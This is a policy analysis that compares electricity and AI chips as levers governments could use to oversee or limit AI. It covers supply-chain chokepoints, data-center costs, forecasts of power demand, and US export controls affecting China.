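# Electricity and Chips as Points of Control over AI

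## What makes chips or electricity a point of control

Modern artificial intelligence depends on large industrial facilities. A company that trains a leading model, or serves one to millions of users, runs tens of thousands of AI chips (processors specialized for AI work) in data centers, which are buildings full of servers and cooling equipment. The computing capacity these chips supply is called compute, and it takes a great deal of electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *AI energy use* that the world's AI data centers had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts by the last quarter of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State.

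Governments that want to limit or oversee advanced AI need something they can restrict, and software is hard to restrict because anyone can copy it. They have focused mostly on chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machinery for making them. Electricity is the other obvious candidate because no chip runs without it, and in many places a large new customer waits years for a connection. Whether a government can use this dependence on electricity to influence AI depends on who controls each stage of the two supply chains.

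### Who can refuse, from the design to the rack

Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the AI chip market, designs its chips with specialized software and sends the designs to another company's factory. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced AI chips, printing the circuits onto silicon wafers with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes those machines. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The memory and processor are then joined in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, see no alternative to TSMC at comparable scale or yield.

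A government or company can refuse a customer at each of these steps. The US government can deny an export license for the chips or the design software, and the Dutch government can deny one for ASML's machines. Companies can also refuse, though less visibly. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists the ways they do this, including how they allocate scarce factory capacity, what licensing terms they set, and whether they support customers in a given country. A single refusal can be enough to stop a customer, because there are almost no other suppliers.

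Supplying electricity involves more people than supplying chips, and each of them can affect fewer data centers. For many of the newest American AI sites, the supply starts with natural gas from a pipeline. A generator burns the gas, either at a distant power plant that feeds the public grid or at a plant on the data center's own land, and a substation lowers the voltage. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes how a central distributor then sends the power through the building, with batteries to cover the first minutes of an outage and diesel generators to cover the rest. Between 70 and 90 percent of the power goes to the server racks, and most of the remainder runs the cooling.

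A pipeline company can refuse to serve a site, an environmental agency can withhold the air permit for its turbines, and a county board can reject the zoning. The utility can also refuse or delay interconnection (the study, approval and wiring that join a large user to the grid). But each of these decisions affects only one site. A developer can apply in the next county if one turns it down, or buy generators if it is stuck in a utility's queue.

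### Four properties of compute, and electricity on the same scale

The standard account of why chips suit regulation comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a report from researchers at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. It describes compute as detectable (outsiders can find it), excludable (its owner can keep others from using it) and quantifiable, with a concentrated supply chain. The report also compares compute with data, algorithms and talent, the other inputs to AI, and only compute scores "high" on any property. The table below shows the report's scores for compute beside scores for electricity on the same scale.

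| Property | Compute | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | High for large sites, low for small ones |
| Excludability | High | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | High for energy, medium for compute |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low worldwide, high locally |

Electricity's greatest strength as a point of control is that heavy use is easy to detect. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking and cooling. All of that power turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site that generates its own power can still be detected, and its turbines may make it easier to spot, although there are no utility billing records to check.

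Sales records have so far accounted for more AI chips than images of data centers have. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, while the data centers it had located held only 15 percent of the total. The comparison is a little unfair because the search for data centers covered only the largest ones, but it suggests that sales records are the better starting point for finding out who has the compute.

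Excludability is harder to score. Whoever physically holds a chip can keep others from using it. In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues mention the crudest method, unplugging it from the network or the power supply. In that sense, electricity is already part of what makes chips excludable. Exclusion is harder from outside the building. A government that wants to deny a data center power has to close off the grid, the gas line, diesel deliveries, solar panels and batteries. A utility that cuts the supply cuts it to the whole site, including any hospital records or payment systems hosted there.

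Electricity is easy to measure because utilities already meter it for billing, but converting megawatts to compute is harder. Pilz and Heim call power capacity one of the most useful proxies for compute, since operators rarely publish the performance of their hardware. They warn, however, that sites differ in efficiency and that each generation of chips does more work with the same energy. A cap of 100 megawatts would therefore allow more compute every year, even if the rule stayed the same. Epoch AI estimates that the main processors use only about 40 percent of an AI data center's power, which adds another source of error.

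The chip supply chain is much more concentrated than the electricity supply chain. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data center processor design above 90 percent and note that the EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than twenty factories that an inspector would need to watch. Electricity can be generated from several fuels, with many kinds of machine. Large gas turbines are the most concentrated part of the chain, but even they have three major makers and plenty of less efficient substitutes. The exception is local distribution, where usually only one company owns the wires at a given address. Each of these companies has a powerful monopoly, but only within its own territory.

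### Watching a hub and closing it

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) offer a way to describe the power these positions confer. They observe that global business tends to pass through a few hubs because hubs are efficient. A state with jurisdiction over a hub can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which one observer could see everyone. It can also keep chosen parties out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

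Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to instruct one another to make payments. By 2016 it served about 11,000 firms and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year, and exclusion from it was a serious threat to any bank. Their other example is the internet. The United States collected vast amounts of intelligence from internet traffic that crossed its territory, but it did not turn that position into a chokepoint, partly because it lacked the domestic institutions and partly because several administrations thought that open networks served the country better. A state with a hub therefore also needs an agency with the legal power to use it, and may be able to gather intelligence through the hub without being able to deny others access.

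Chips fit this theory well. Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, calls compute almost a textbook case of both effects, with Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the large American cloud companies as the hubs. Energy, by contrast, he describes as shaping who can host AI "without anyone needing to decide". Farrell and Newman write that their argument fails for oil because the market has so many suppliers that it offers "no single point of control", and fuel for generators is much closer to oil than to SWIFT. The grid does have hubs, in its substations and control rooms, but they mostly serve customers in the same country, so controlling them gives a government power mainly over its own residents.

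Chip chokepoints weaken with use. When the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, Beijing began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. China now has a parallel industry around Huawei's processors, though Ereli judges that it is still constrained at the leading edge. How long a chokepoint lasts depends on how quickly the target can replace the supplier. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* therefore looks beyond market share to switching costs, stockpiles, and the time needed to qualify a new supplier and build new capacity. That time is months or a few years for a generator, but much longer for the most advanced chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

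### Scarcity is not control

Much of the current discussion of power and AI concerns shortage. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI), calls the interconnection queue, the supply of transformers and local permitting "strategic bottlenecks". *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise raises the concern that available power could limit American innovation. Both describe a binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits growth at a given moment, and they may well be right about particular regions. A chokepoint, by contrast, is a hard-to-replace input that a few actors supply and can deny to others.

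Scarcity and control are separate properties of an input. SWIFT was a chokepoint even though its messages were never scarce. Electricity in a crowded region is scarce, but the shortage delays careful and reckless developers alike, and nobody has chosen whom to hold back. A shortage gives control only if some authority can decide who gets the next hundred megawatts, and if the developers it passes over can't find that power elsewhere while the delay still matters. In the United States, a utility with a queue and a regulator with legal authority over that queue might meet both conditions. Abroad, the first condition fails because no American official decides who connects to a foreign grid.

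### Two views of electricity as a lever

The case against electricity as a point of control is that it is plentiful, one source can replace another, and any control over it is local. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) estimates that American AI data centers will need 30 to 80 gigawatts by 2030, and tests its argument against a demand of 100. The largest turbine makers plan to produce well over 200 gigawatts of gas generation by then, though much of it will go to other buyers. Solar installation at the 2024 rate would add another 200 gigawatts of capacity, equivalent to perhaps 40 gigawatts of continuous power. The grid also has spare capacity most of the time because it is sized for the hottest afternoons. The paper cites an estimate that the grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centers cut their annual use by 0.25 percent, spread over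 about 85 hours a year. It concludes that getting power will delay construction by months, not years, and that companies will pay a premium for power because chips cost so much more.

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, made a similar argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026. He tracks more than sixteen makers of gas-fired generating equipment, from converted aircraft engines to ship engines, and expects about half of new data center capacity to have its own power by the end of the decade. He considers permits a nuisance, but thinks developers can choose among fifty states. Global figures also support the argument. Data centers use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) puts AI's share of the growth in demand this decade at less than a tenth. If all this is right, the authorities lose little oversight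 when a data center leaves the grid, because the connection never gave them much control.

However, Epoch AI and Patel were asking whether power would slow down American companies with enormous budgets and a government eager to see them build, not writing about regulation. Patel says the Trump administration made air permits much easier to get. A company whose government wanted to stop it would have a harder time getting the same substitutes, since gas lines and turbines also require someone's consent.

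Some people in AI safety hold the opposing view, that siting, permits and fuel are an independent point of control. They argue that the officials who grant air permits and grid connections are not those who license chip exports, so a failure in one system need not carry over to the other. For example, someone who smuggles chips past export controls still needs a site with enough power to run them. This view combines ideas from people with different aims. Writers on energy policy say that large sites depend on slow, local approvals, and some writers on AI agreements want to monitor electricity use. Of the eight proposals for international AI treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include monitoring of power consumption.

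This view is also supported by the fact that a chip needs electricity for as long as it runs, whatever its age and however its owner got it. An export license applies only once, when the chip is sold, and Barnett considers tracking new chips much easier than recovering those already sold. But it remains doubtful that the various electricity permits are independent controls. If a developer can replace a utility with a pipeline, and a pipeline with solar panels, several permits may amount to one weak control that a determined builder can avoid by moving.

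### What a lever might be for

People who disagree about whether electricity is a useful point of control often have different purposes in mind. The least demanding is detection, which means learning that a large site exists, who runs it and roughly how big it is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes doing this with infrared images, documents from data center suppliers and inspections for hidden rooms. Power demand could serve the same purpose, and is most useful domestically, where a regulator can require a utility to hand over its records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly concludes that monitoring data centers may be sufficient for domestic regulation, but that tracking chips is likely more useful between rivals, who might build data centers in secret.

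A point of control can also be used to cause delay. A government that wanted time to test a dangerous model might welcome the "months" Epoch AI refers to, though an investor would see them differently. An authority can attach conditions too, such as granting the connection or permit only if the operator accepts inspections or agrees to cut its demand on request. This works only if the operator would rather comply than go elsewhere.

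Cutting the electricity can shut down a running site, but this is harder to do from outside the building. Proposals for AI treaties keep the option in reserve. Barnett describes a last resort in which states power down their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it, which would also stop everything useful the chips were doing. He assumes that the state controls the building. If a utility cuts the supply from outside, nearly every data center can switch to batteries and diesel generators kept for outages, and a site with its own gas plant may not be affected.

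The hardest use of a point of control is to prevent a chosen company or country from ever getting the computing capacity. Export controls on chips try to do this, but some chips still get through. Restricting electricity could do it only if the target had nowhere else to build and no other source of power. Against a foreign state, the nearest equivalent would be to withhold the turbines or fuel it has to import.

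## What chips and power cost in a one-gigawatt AI campus

A government could use electricity against a data center either by raising its price or by withholding it. The two methods have very different effects, mainly because electricity costs so little compared with the chips it runs. This section uses a campus of one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, as its example because several companies are now building at that scale. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

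### The annual bill

A megawatt is a rate of drawing power, and a megawatt-hour is the energy a site uses when it draws one megawatt for an hour. The annual electricity bill is therefore the load times the 8,760 hours in a year times the price. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that gives

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $60 per MWh = about $530 million.

Chips and buildings last for years, so their cost is spread over their working lives. Suppose the chips cost $7 billion a year, the buildings $1 billion, and electricity $500 million. Electricity is then about 6 percent of the total, and tripling its price raises the total by only 12 percent. If the chips sit idle for a month, the company loses $583 million, which is more than it spends on electricity in a year.

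Those capital costs are only assumptions, but Epoch AI has published a cost model with sourced figures. It describes a campus owned by a large American cloud company, with one gigawatt of computing equipment built around Nvidia's GB200 systems. The model converts each purchase price to an annual cost with a capital recovery factor, which works like the payment on a mortgage:

factor = r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

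Here r is the annual cost of capital and n is the asset's life in years. Epoch AI's factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, so $1 billion of servers costs $240 million a year and $1 billion of buildings costs $130 million.

The total comes to $8.5 billion a year, including staff, maintenance and taxes. Epoch AI assumes a power price of $83.40 per megawatt-hour, rather than $60, but also assumes that the equipment draws only 71 percent of its maximum power on average. Cooling and other overheads add 14 percent to that draw. The electricity bill is about $590 million a year, or 7 percent of the total.

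The result depends most on how long the chips last. Epoch AI also gives totals for chip lifespans of three and seven years, and the table shows the results calculated from each total.

| Case | Annual cost | Electricity's share | Rise in cost if the power price triples | Cost of an idle month, excluding electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed costs, $60 power | $8.5 billion | 6% | 12% | $670 million |
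| Epoch AI, standard case | $8.5 billion | 7% | 14% | $660 million |
| Epoch AI, three-year chips | $13 billion | 5% | 9% | $1,030 million |
| Epoch AI, seven-year chips | $7 billion | 8% | 17% | $530 million |

The result for tripled electricity prices holds up well, with total costs rising by between 9 and 17 percent. The result for the idle month is less secure. In Epoch AI's standard case, one month of all the costs other than electricity is slightly more than a year's power bill, but if the chips are assumed to last seven years, it is slightly less. If only the cost of the chips is counted, they would probably have to sit idle for five or six weeks to match the bill. A month's delay still costs about as much as a year of electricity, and the argument that follows needs only this rough match.

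Newer chips make electricity a smaller share of the cost. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that a one-gigawatt campus using Nvidia's latest platform could cost $47 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which summarizes research by the brokerage Bernstein, attributes close to a third of capital spending to mechanical and electrical systems. With that split and Epoch AI's factors, a $47 billion campus costs about $10 billion a year to own and power, and electricity makes up just under 6 percent of that annual cost.

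### Why a tax on electricity does little

AI companies want electricity only to run their chips, so their demand for it depends on the demand for compute. Economists call this derived demand. Electricity is also a small share of the campus's costs, so even a large change in its price has a small effect on the price of compute. If a tax tripled the price of power and the campus passed the whole increase on to its customers, customers who kept their spending the same would buy about one-eighth less compute. To double the cost of running the campus, the tax would have to reach about $1,200 per megawatt-hour, fourteen times the price of the electricity itself.

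Companies seem willing to pay far more to get power sooner. According to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, xAI rented mobile gas generators in Memphis because the wait for the grid was so long, despite a much higher unit cost than a large power plant. Cheap electricity doesn't help much. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* concludes that the United States can build much more cost-efficient data centers than China can, even though people commonly believe China has cheaper power.

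A very high price can still give an AI company reason to use less power for a few hours. If its compute sells for what it costs to supply, each megawatt-hour produces about $1,200 of compute, so the company would do better to pause when electricity costs more than that. Wholesale prices sometimes go that high. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) gives the example of drying a load of laundry, which uses four kilowatt-hours and can cost as much as $20 at wholesale prices, or $5,000 per megawatt-hour. A data center that had to pay such prices would have good reason to cut its use at the peak, but it would run as usual for the rest of the year.

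### Why a refusal can do a lot

The economist Alfred Marshall described a similar situation in 1890. Plastering is a small part of the cost of a house, so builders will pay plasterers much higher wages if they have to. But if the plasterers go on strike, nobody can finish a house. In the same way, a data center can easily afford expensive electricity but can't run without any.

A refusal by regulators can affect even a project that could easily have paid more for its fuel. New Mexico regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant to serve Project Jupiter, a data center Oracle plans in the state. Oracle then issued a force majeure notice, which a company uses to protect itself when events beyond its control prevent it from meeting a contract (The Week, *Data centers*, 2026). Oracle still appears to owe some payments to the project's financiers, even if it can defer the rent (Bryant, *The AI giants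 are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, 2026). The company has told investors that the project is on track, so the refusal has added cost and uncertainty without stopping it.

Marshall's argument requires that builders have no good substitute for plaster, and the comparison with electricity is weakest on this point. A company with idle chips would gain by paying anything up to about $1,200 per megawatt-hour to run them. That price would cover very inefficient generators and many other sources that would make no sense for an ordinary factory. Because electricity is a small share of the company's costs, a tax on it is ineffective, and the company can also afford to get around a refusal to supply it. A refusal is therefore a strong control only if it also blocks the expensive alternatives.

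One of those alternatives is to spread the work over several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a ten-gigawatt training run that uses spare capacity at existing gas plants. It concludes that companies would prefer giant campuses, but that utilities are unlikely to stop AI from scaling by refusing to serve them. A single utility's ability to block a site therefore gives it less control over AI than the site's size suggests.

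The cost of a delay also depends on how early the company learns about it. The $660 million a month figure assumes that the chips have already arrived. According to Bryant, Amazon's managers say the company typically buys servers only a few months before a data center opens. If a utility announces a two-year wait at the start, a company like Amazon can delay buying the chips, so it loses the profit it would have made but not the chips' value. A refusal just before opening is much more expensive. Who pays for a delay depends on the contracts. Nscale, a London startup, has a $44.6 billion agreement to supply Anthropic with compute, and Anthropic may be able to end the agreement without liability if Nscale misses its deadlines.

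An early warning therefore has a drawback for a government that wants less compute in total, because another company can buy the chips that the first decides not to buy. If the growth of AI is limited more by chips than by power, somebody else will install them, and the refusal will only change where they run. If power is the tighter limit, there may be no electricity available to run them elsewhere.

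### How much power AI is expected to need

The most detailed forecast is *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute produced with Epoch AI. It put American AI capacity at 5 gigawatts and projected more than 50 by 2030. Over the same period, it projected that the power demand of the largest training runs would rise from 100–150 megawatts to more than 4 gigawatts.

The forecast for training runs starts with the compute used to train leading models, which has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. EPRI assumes that hardware will do 33 to 52 percent more work per unit of energy each year, and that training runs will get 10 to 20 percent longer, which spreads the work over more days. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, dividing that growth by the gains in efficiency and run length gives growth in power demand of about 2.3 to 2.9 times a year, compared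 with 2.2 times recently. Demand would grow faster because training runs already last more than 100 days, and companies can't keep making them longer without falling behind their competitors.

Other forecasts differ in what they cover, so their totals aren't directly comparable. CSIS cites SemiAnalysis data showing that more than 80 gigawatts of American data center capacity could open by 2030. The bank Morgan Stanley expects the capacity of all data centers worldwide, including those not used for AI, to grow from 136 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 316 in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026).

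Many forecasts of AI power demand are based on forecasts of chip sales. An analyst estimates how many chips factories will ship and multiplies that by the power each chip needs. If factories produce fewer chips than expected, electricity demand will also be lower than forecast.

### Epoch AI and CSIS on whether America will run short

CSIS calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American compute. Its 2025 paper reports waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, and says the big cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already had. Epoch AI, by contrast, expected delays of only months.

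CSIS and Epoch AI both treat the price of electricity as a secondary concern. CSIS says developers care far more about "speed-to-power", the time it takes to get electricity to a site, than about what the electricity costs. Epoch AI observes that chips cost roughly ten times as much as power in current leading data centers. The two sources disagree about whether developers can get power sooner by paying more.

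Part of the disagreement between CSIS and Epoch AI comes from how they count spare capacity. The nominal capacity of American power plants was 172 gigawatts higher in 2025 than in 2010. CSIS discounts each kind of plant by how much grid planners can rely on it when demand peaks, counting 84 percent of a coal plant's capacity but only 13 percent of a solar farm's. By that measure, capacity has stagnated and may have fallen, and CSIS sees effectively no spare capacity nationally. Epoch AI looks at the rest of the year, when much of the grid is idle. They can both be right, because a data center that draws full power during a heatwave needs new plants, while one that can be curtailed (have its power cut by order or agreement) can mostly use existing ones.

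Curtailment looks like a good deal for the developer. Giving up 0.25 percent of a year's compute, the amount in the study Epoch AI cites, would cost the model campus about $20 million, while each month of waiting with chips in place would cost $660 million. But Epoch AI admits that nobody has tried curtailment at close to 100 gigawatts. When PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed a version that could become mandatory, technology companies and utilities objected.

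They also read the history differently. CSIS argues that two decades of flat electricity use left the industry with habits and rules unsuited to growth. Epoch AI points out that real electricity prices were also flat, and infers that America didn't build much because nobody needed more. An extra 100 gigawatts by 2030 would require growth of 2 to 3 percent a year, which the country last managed in the 1980s. This is a reasonable argument that the growth is possible, but it is less useful for predicting how soon a particular site can connect.

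On that question, the evidence from the grid supports CSIS. Works in Progress argues that America has enough electricity but can't connect it quickly. The median new power plant waited 55 months for interconnection in 2023, up from less than 20 in 2005. In Texas, data center connection requests totaled 143.5 gigawatts in October 2025, far above the state grid's record demand of 85.9. Many of these requests are speculative, and developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the connection requests filed since 2000.

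The queue's rules also affect who controls it. American grids mostly serve applicants in order of arrival, so officials can't choose among them. Works in Progress prefers an auction, and several grid operators have proposed fast tracks for the power plants they consider most useful. If grids applied these ideas to data centers, an auction would favor AI companies, since they can outbid almost anyone. A fast track run by officials would give a government more influence, because the officials would decide which projects deserved it.

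### Which input is scarcer in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, many people in the industry were blaming a lack of power. Bryant quotes Morgan Stanley's analysts as writing that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". The bank expects American developers to be short of 32 gigawatts by 2028, about 34 percent of what they need. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) notes that this already allows for gas turbines and fuel cells. Li Jia (李佳), in *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, puts these at about 19 gigawatts from on-site turbines and engines and 6 from Bloom Energy fuel cells. Li also reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and Hock Tan of Broadcom described power as harder to arrange than chips or memory.

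Li writes that Oracle's 1.3-gigawatt project in Wisconsin may not have full power until October 2028 because the approval process for its transmission line had to restart. Bryant cites figures from the research firm Currence showing that half of the large data center projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground by October. Stan (2026) reports in *Data centre firms say the AI bottleneck is now power and labour* that the wait for power in Europe is years long.

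But some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A project that hasn't broken ground may lack financing, workers or a tenant rather than power. SemiAnalysis (2026) disputes the popular claim that half of the American capacity due in 2026 has been canceled, and reports that Microsoft alone signed contracts for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site power during the year. Morgan Stanley's 32-gigawatt gap is a forecast that compares expected chip sales with expected power. If the power doesn't arrive, companies can order fewer chips or install them in other countries, so the gap may never leave that many servers without power.

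The claim that companies have chips they can't plug in is harder to check. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) reports in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, also on Wallstreetcn, that AI companies hold almost $350 billion of assets not yet in service. At $30 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for roughly 7 to 12 gigawatts of data centers. Morgan Stanley's worldwide forecast implies that the industry will add about 45 gigawatts a year, so these assets equal two or three months of building. An industry growing this fast would have that much unfinished work even if every site got its power on time. Some chips are surely waiting for electricity, but we can't tell how many from the total.

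Chips remain scarce. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* found that TSMC's customers were still asking for more. The Week describes AI companies spending billions to secure memory. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for the output of AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still said demand for AI chips was outstripping supply. Companies wouldn't compete so hard for chips and memory if they expected them to sit unused. But these shortages don't prove that power is plentiful, since a lack of powered sites would also make compute scarce.

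It seems most likely that chip production limits the world's total compute, while power determines where and when many of the chips start running. Epoch AI's forecast of "months" of delay now looks optimistic for some large American sites, though not yet for the industry as a whole. In November, Morgan Stanley estimated that about 5 gigawatts of American capacity might open a year late, in 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). That delay is long for the companies involved, but it affects only a small part of the capacity the country is building.

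If this is right, refusing power to an American site in 2026 would mostly move chips elsewhere. Li reports that Morgan Stanley has lowered its forecast of America's share of the world's compute from 60 percent to 55. The bank doubts that much more can move quickly, because European permits are slow and investors worry about political risk in the Middle East. The harder it is to move chips, the more a refusal of power would reduce the world's total compute. By 2028, the balance could shift from moving chips toward reducing the total if chip factories expand faster than the grid.

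## China and the Gulf states: ample electricity, restricted chips

China and the Gulf monarchies can add electricity quickly, but they depend on other countries, above all the United States, for the best AI chips. They are therefore the nearest thing to a natural experiment on whether electricity or chips matter more. The comparison is rough because Chinese AI companies have less money than their American rivals and the Gulf states have only recently begun to build large data centers.

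### China's electricity and its chips

China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, according to its National Energy Administration, and more than that in 2025. The United States added about 50 gigawatts in 2024. Most of the Chinese additions were solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their rated capacity. But even a fifth of 430 gigawatts is almost three times the power capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025.

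Data centers use little of China's electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated that Chinese data centers of all kinds used about 100 terawatt-hours (100 million megawatt-hours) in 2024, roughly 1 percent of the country's consumption. *Escape Velocity*, a forecast by the consultancy Futurum, projects that electricity use by China's AI data centers will grow from 33 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 198 in 2030, and describes energy as an obstacle China has already overcome.

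Compute is harder to count. Researchers usually convert each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the compute Chinese companies get by every route, including renting chips abroad.

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
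| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

China's total is about an eighth of the world's compute. Excluding rented chips, it is 1.8 million, or 9 percent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* similarly finds from customs records that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States.

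A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on demand for Chinese models, also reached 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Its sister article describes this agreement as encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the second figure depends on an assumed utilization rate. The demand estimate starts from a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that the whole fleet runs at 20 percent utilization. At 40 percent, the same method would give 1.4 million.

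China can easily power the AI chips it has. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts each. Even if every AI chip in China were that inefficient, together they would draw less than 4 gigawatts, about 1 percent of the generating capacity the country added in 2024.

Horinger also gives an idea of what China can build with cheap land and power but without the best chips. Workers began clearing the site in October 2023, the first AI building was running by June 2025, and two more had opened by August 2026. Yet the campus has only 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's estimate uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent for racks in the surrounding development zone. Some empty racks are normal in a new zone,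 but they suggest that electricity isn't limiting it. Futurum quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying of China, "They have datacenters that are sitting completely empty, fully powered."

### US chip controls in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, has been revising its chip rules since October 2022. The first version set limits on both a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making chips with slower connections, which Chinese customers bought legally for a year until BIS tightened the limits. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of the H200, a newer relative of the H100, but ample memory bandwidth, which helps when serving a model to users. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US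 government required a license for them in April 2025.

The United States then loosened its policy. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried this out in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Under the rule, shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, exports must not divert factory capacity from American customers, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. More powerful chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, remain off limits.

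The rules have become stricter for Chinese companies abroad. In guidance from May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a license to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever its data center is. Chinese companies could still rent chips that others owned. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to prevent the use of remote computing in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

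The new rule covers exporters who know that their chips will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Their servers would draw about one megawatt, a tenth of the smallest load that satellites can reliably detect, so BIS will have to rely on customer records to enforce the rule.

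Data centers that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned operators. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those five countries. BIS skipped the usual consultation and is taking comments until January 2027, so the details may still change.

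### How much of the gap comes from the controls

The argument that export controls work rests mainly on the limits of Chinese chip manufacturing. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, and SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits only about half as many transistors into each square millimeter as TSMC does.

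Memory is an even tighter limit. The fastest AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's Huawei chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese memory, its output would be around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

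Huawei would be behind even without export controls. Its software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it couldn't complete the run even with help from Huawei's engineers. Chinese AI companies also have less to spend. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the two years before October 2022, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chip freely, but ChinaTalk estimates that they bought only about 62,000 H100-equivalents of it. Demand was low everywhere then, so we can't infer from this what they would buy today. Part of China's shortfall in chips is also its own choice, because Beijing has discouraged purchases of some Nvidia chips.

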